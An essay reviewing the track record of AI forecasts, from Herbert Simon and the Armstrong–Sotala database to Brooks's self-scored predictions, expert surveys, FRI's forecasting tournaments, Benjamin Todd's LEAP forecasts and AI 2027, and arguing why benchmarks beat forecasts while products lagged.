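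The J-curve can also be used to excuse a failing technology, because one that never raises productivity would look just as bad in its first few years. A better early sign is whether organizations are changing how they work, as factories did when they gave each machine its own motor. The MASAI trial in Sweden changed breast screening in this way, using AI to select which mammograms needed a second reader. In most American hospitals, a doctor still reads every scan and AI is an extra tool.

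## How past AI forecasts turned out

Hinton's advice about radiologists and the old target dates for self-driving cars are famous partly because they were so wrong. Forecasts that were accurate or too cautious get less attention, so a few well-known failures can't show which way AI forecasters usually err. To find that out, we need larger collections of forecasts and forecasters who score their own past predictions.

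### Always about twenty years away

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in forecasts like these in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Their database contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years, but about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had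 already passed showed a similar pattern.

A test of 55 predictions did not support the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts did no better than non-experts. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for who was an expert. They had misread a column about how each forecaster reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one option. Brooks and Kurzweil were each counted as both expert and non-expert, because they had sometimes given reasons for a date and sometimes relied on their own authority.

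Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' actual fields.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show which group is most accurate, because many of the predicted dates are still in the future. AGI researchers may be the most optimistic simply because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

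Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake but defended the paper's broader conclusion that experts predict AI badly. The experts still disagreed widely with each other, and many of their past predictions had failed. Psychologists have found that experts do best when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts that AI will arrive in 2040 gets none for decades.

Forecasts that cluster around 20 years ahead can be reasonable. If human-level AI depended on a breakthrough with a 3.4% chance of happening each year, the median wait would be 20 years in 1965, and still 20 years in 2005 if nobody had made the breakthrough by then. But a forecaster who reasons this way should also give a very wide range of dates.

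Simon may not have been typical of his time either. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that the few public predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, but answers to a larger early survey were not. In general, survey respondents give dates about a decade later than people who volunteer a prediction in public. So a history based on famous quotations will make the field look more overconfident than it was.

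### Brooks marks his own work

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. One of his biggest surprises was the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. He calculates this as 38% a year, the kind of sustained exponential growth he usually warns people not to expect.

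His record on language models is mixed. He predicted that researchers would agree on a "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already written the key paper. Both parts came true. The paper was *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer in June 2017. He was also quite close in expecting a laboratory demonstration of a conversational program with long-term context no earlier than 2023, and deployed systems around 2025. But he admits he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models, and says he was lucky with the date.

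Progress on home robots has been slower than even Brooks expected. He predicted that no lab would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, before 2026, and that no such robot would be sold, even as an expensive product, before 2030. In his mid-2026 review, he wrote that no lab had yet done this. The homes in promotional videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. A company Brooks co-founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots, so he knows the problem well, though he also has a long-standing public position to defend.

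He sees no reliable demonstration of a robot that can help an elderly person out of bed, wash them or help them use the toilet, let alone all three. He had predicted that such robots would arrive no earlier than 2028, and declared that prediction correct 18 months early.

"No earlier than" is a lenient way to predict, because Brooks would be right about the robot whether it arrived in 2029 or never. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table about cars sets a deadline. He predicted that a major city would ban cars with drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he considers that prediction in "grave danger". He expects to mark his predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong", even though he calls them wildly optimistic.

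Some of his other predictions were about what people would write, such as that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over. Journalists can publish such stories whether or not they are true, so we can learn little about the technology from that prediction.

His "hemming and hawing" label also makes his scoring more lenient. He uses it when something seems to have happened before his predicted date but isn't what companies promised, such as driverless taxis that get help from remote staff. But he made one prediction harder to meet by counting services like Waymo's as driverless taxis. He had predicted that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. He still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to 50 in 2027.

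The scoring should also account for what others believed in 2018, when Waymo was planning a million trips a day within two years. Predicting then that little would happen before a certain date was risky, and investors who followed that prediction would have saved a lot of money. The same prediction about robots and the elderly would be less impressive today.

### Surveys that moved the wrong way

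Surveys avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose the questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys about human-level AI, the first from 1972. Most of their combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but after 2016 the dates moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070.

Just before ChatGPT's release, forecasts had been moving later, though some of that drift may have occurred because the surveys asked different people different questions. After the release, the forecasts moved sharply the other way. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the largest survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues.

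Forecasts about particular tasks were more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports Katja Grace's 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, who expected AI to outdo people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. The date for translation looks about right, and the date for essays was roughly three years too late. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits the surveyed experts with predicting the AI revolution.

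### A gold medal at 2.3%

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks to humanity. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

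Superforecasters and experts were both much too cautious in their AI forecasts. As Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI system achieved that score in July 2025.

One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But the tournament's forecasters also predicted scores on three AI benchmarks. The superforecasters gave the actual results chances of 7%, 9% and 20%, and the experts gave them 25%, 21% and 44%. If the four questions had been unrelated, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

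The four results were related, since better language models raised all the scores together, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Still, the experts were less surprised than the superforecasters on every question. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is little evidence of the same advantage on technical subjects.

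### Todd's five forecasts

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI now runs, as a repeated survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his and other people's forecasts with what had happened.

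| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
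| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. The other three results were within his stated ranges or on course to be. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even have been too high.

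He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that experts underestimated it less, and that only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, "and only a little". His rule of thumb is that whatever the company heads expect in six months takes six to 18. That delay is small, but if the same factor applied to longer forecasts, something they expect in five years could take 15.

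Todd blames his errors partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess far too low.

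FRI wrote the panel's questions, so Todd couldn't pick them to suit his argument. But two of the five questions concern benchmark scores and a third concerns METR's tests, and his two clear misses were both on benchmarks. He and most forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic output or employment by now. His article, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, supports the narrower claim that people underestimated test scores and revenue.

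Maths is a partial exception, because AI's success there went beyond tests. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would do this by December 2027. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026 an OpenAI model appeared to have solved one of them, though formal acceptance could take years.

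Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. That was reasonable, and OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks show such a gap. But maths research is more like a benchmark than most research is, because a proof can be checked line by line.

### How fast was *AI 2027*?

The *AI 2027* scenario looked extreme when it came out in April 2025. Todd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, that events have since moved 70–90% as fast as it described. At 80% of the predicted pace, events the scenario dated to December 2026 would happen in May 2027. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

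This was good forecasting, though the group graded its own predictions and the scenario's most dramatic ones can't be checked yet. The scenario showed what its writers considered the single most likely course. This was faster than their median forecast because AI progress could take decades longer than they described but could hardly be much faster.

Naam compared the scenario with real research tasks and found an error of more than 100-fold. Slow progress can't explain an error that large. If a quantity was forecast to double every four months but moved at only 70–90% of that pace, after 18 months it would be below the forecast by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. Most of the gap must come from the difference between METR's tasks and real ones, which Naam acknowledges the scenario's writers had warned about.

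In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year account of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well, and he has no obvious reason to flatter Kokotajlo, since he is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we are more likely to hear about those who turned out to be right.

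### The same years, the opposite verdict

In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata checked predictions about 2025 that people had made since 2023 and found that most overestimated AI. She warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. FRI's panel avoids this by asking everyone the same questions.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the forecast of a gold medal in maths had come true. The failures were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five hand-picked forecasts on an unsigned website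 are no basis for a success rate, but they show how much the results depend on which questions are asked.

Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2026 that the company had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", as Thubron reports in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that half of such jobs could disappear within five years. He has also softened his tone since, though the period his forecast covers doesn't end until 2030.

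The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to sound reassuring. But the change of tone also fits the evidence it cites from the Yale Budget Lab, which has found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Forecasts can also fail when forecasters assume that progress in one area will spread to others. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people in the industry hoped that training models to reason about maths and code would also improve them at messier work. This hope had some basis, because training models to follow instructions had helped with nearly everything. During 2025 it became clear that the gains from reasoning weren't spreading in the same way, and enthusiasm faded, even though scores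 in maths and programming exceeded the forecasts in Todd's table.

### Any one of five, or all five

Forecasters may err in opposite directions on benchmarks and products because the two kinds of question are structured differently. If the question is whether AI will reach a certain score by a certain date, one success by any company's model is enough, usually at any price. If five companies each have an independent 30% chance of reaching the score, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A forecaster who considers only one typical company will be far too pessimistic.

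A product must meet several conditions at once. To replace a hotel's night receptionist, an AI system must be able to do the job, do it reliably, cost less than a person, satisfy the insurers and be acceptable to guests. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met by a certain date, the chance that all five are met is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A forecaster who considers only the first would estimate 80%, which is far too optimistic.

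In practice, the chances aren't independent, because companies copy each other's methods and cheaper models are often more reliable too. If the correlation is strong enough, both effects shrink. But the pattern still fits most of the record. Forecasters underestimated progress on olympiad maths and FrontierMath, where one model had to succeed once. They overestimated progress on robotaxis and the replacement of radiologists, where every requirement had to be met, from handling rare road conditions to getting insurance.

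Revenue fits this pattern less well, because it depends on real customers yet grew faster than superforecasters expected. One explanation is that companies can pay for AI that helps their staff without trusting it to do a whole job, so less has to go right to sell AI than to replace a worker with it. That would also be consistent with the lack of a large effect on employment.

### Lines against judgement

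*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins, 2013) compared forecasting methods using old forecasts about many technologies. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, so experts seemed better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods seemed better for predicting when. Forecasts that got the timing wrong were as likely to be too early as too late.

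Comparing experts with extrapolation is a little unfair to the experts, because people tend to extrapolate quantities that already have a steady record and ask experts about everything else. Still, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-running study of political forecasting in which experts also did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

People have recently used both expert judgment and trend extrapolation to predict when AI will match top human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that in autumn 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said this would take 10–15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight line through language models' scores on ForecastBench, its benchmark comparing them with superforecasters at predicting real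 events. This gave late 2026, with an interval from about the end of 2025 to early 2028.

By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Linear extrapolation, in the strict sense of equal gains in equal periods, worked well over about a year, predicting parity a few months too late. Cowen's forecast was about right and Silver's was far off.

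In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result because FRI compared the models with a frozen set of human forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers, and experiments have shown that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. If Silver meant superforecasters at their best, his forecast hasn't failed yet. The trend line predicted a score on ForecastBench, but it doesn't define what counts as "matching top forecasters."

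Forecasters' judgement can improve with practice when they learn the results quickly. Todd says he corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025, after the first results came in, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. This is his own assessment of a small number of forecasts, but it fits what we would expect from the psychological research. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

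Armstrong and Sotala thought the best forecasting method also depends on what progress requires. People can predict "grind", such as the steady work of thousands of chip engineers, fairly well, but they can't predict "insight". The 2012 paper's example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been attempting since the nineteenth century. Hardly anyone would name a date for a proof. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved it with Claude's help, and Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof. A forecaster who extended the trend in maths scores might have expected AI to help solve some famous problem around then, but couldn't have known which one.
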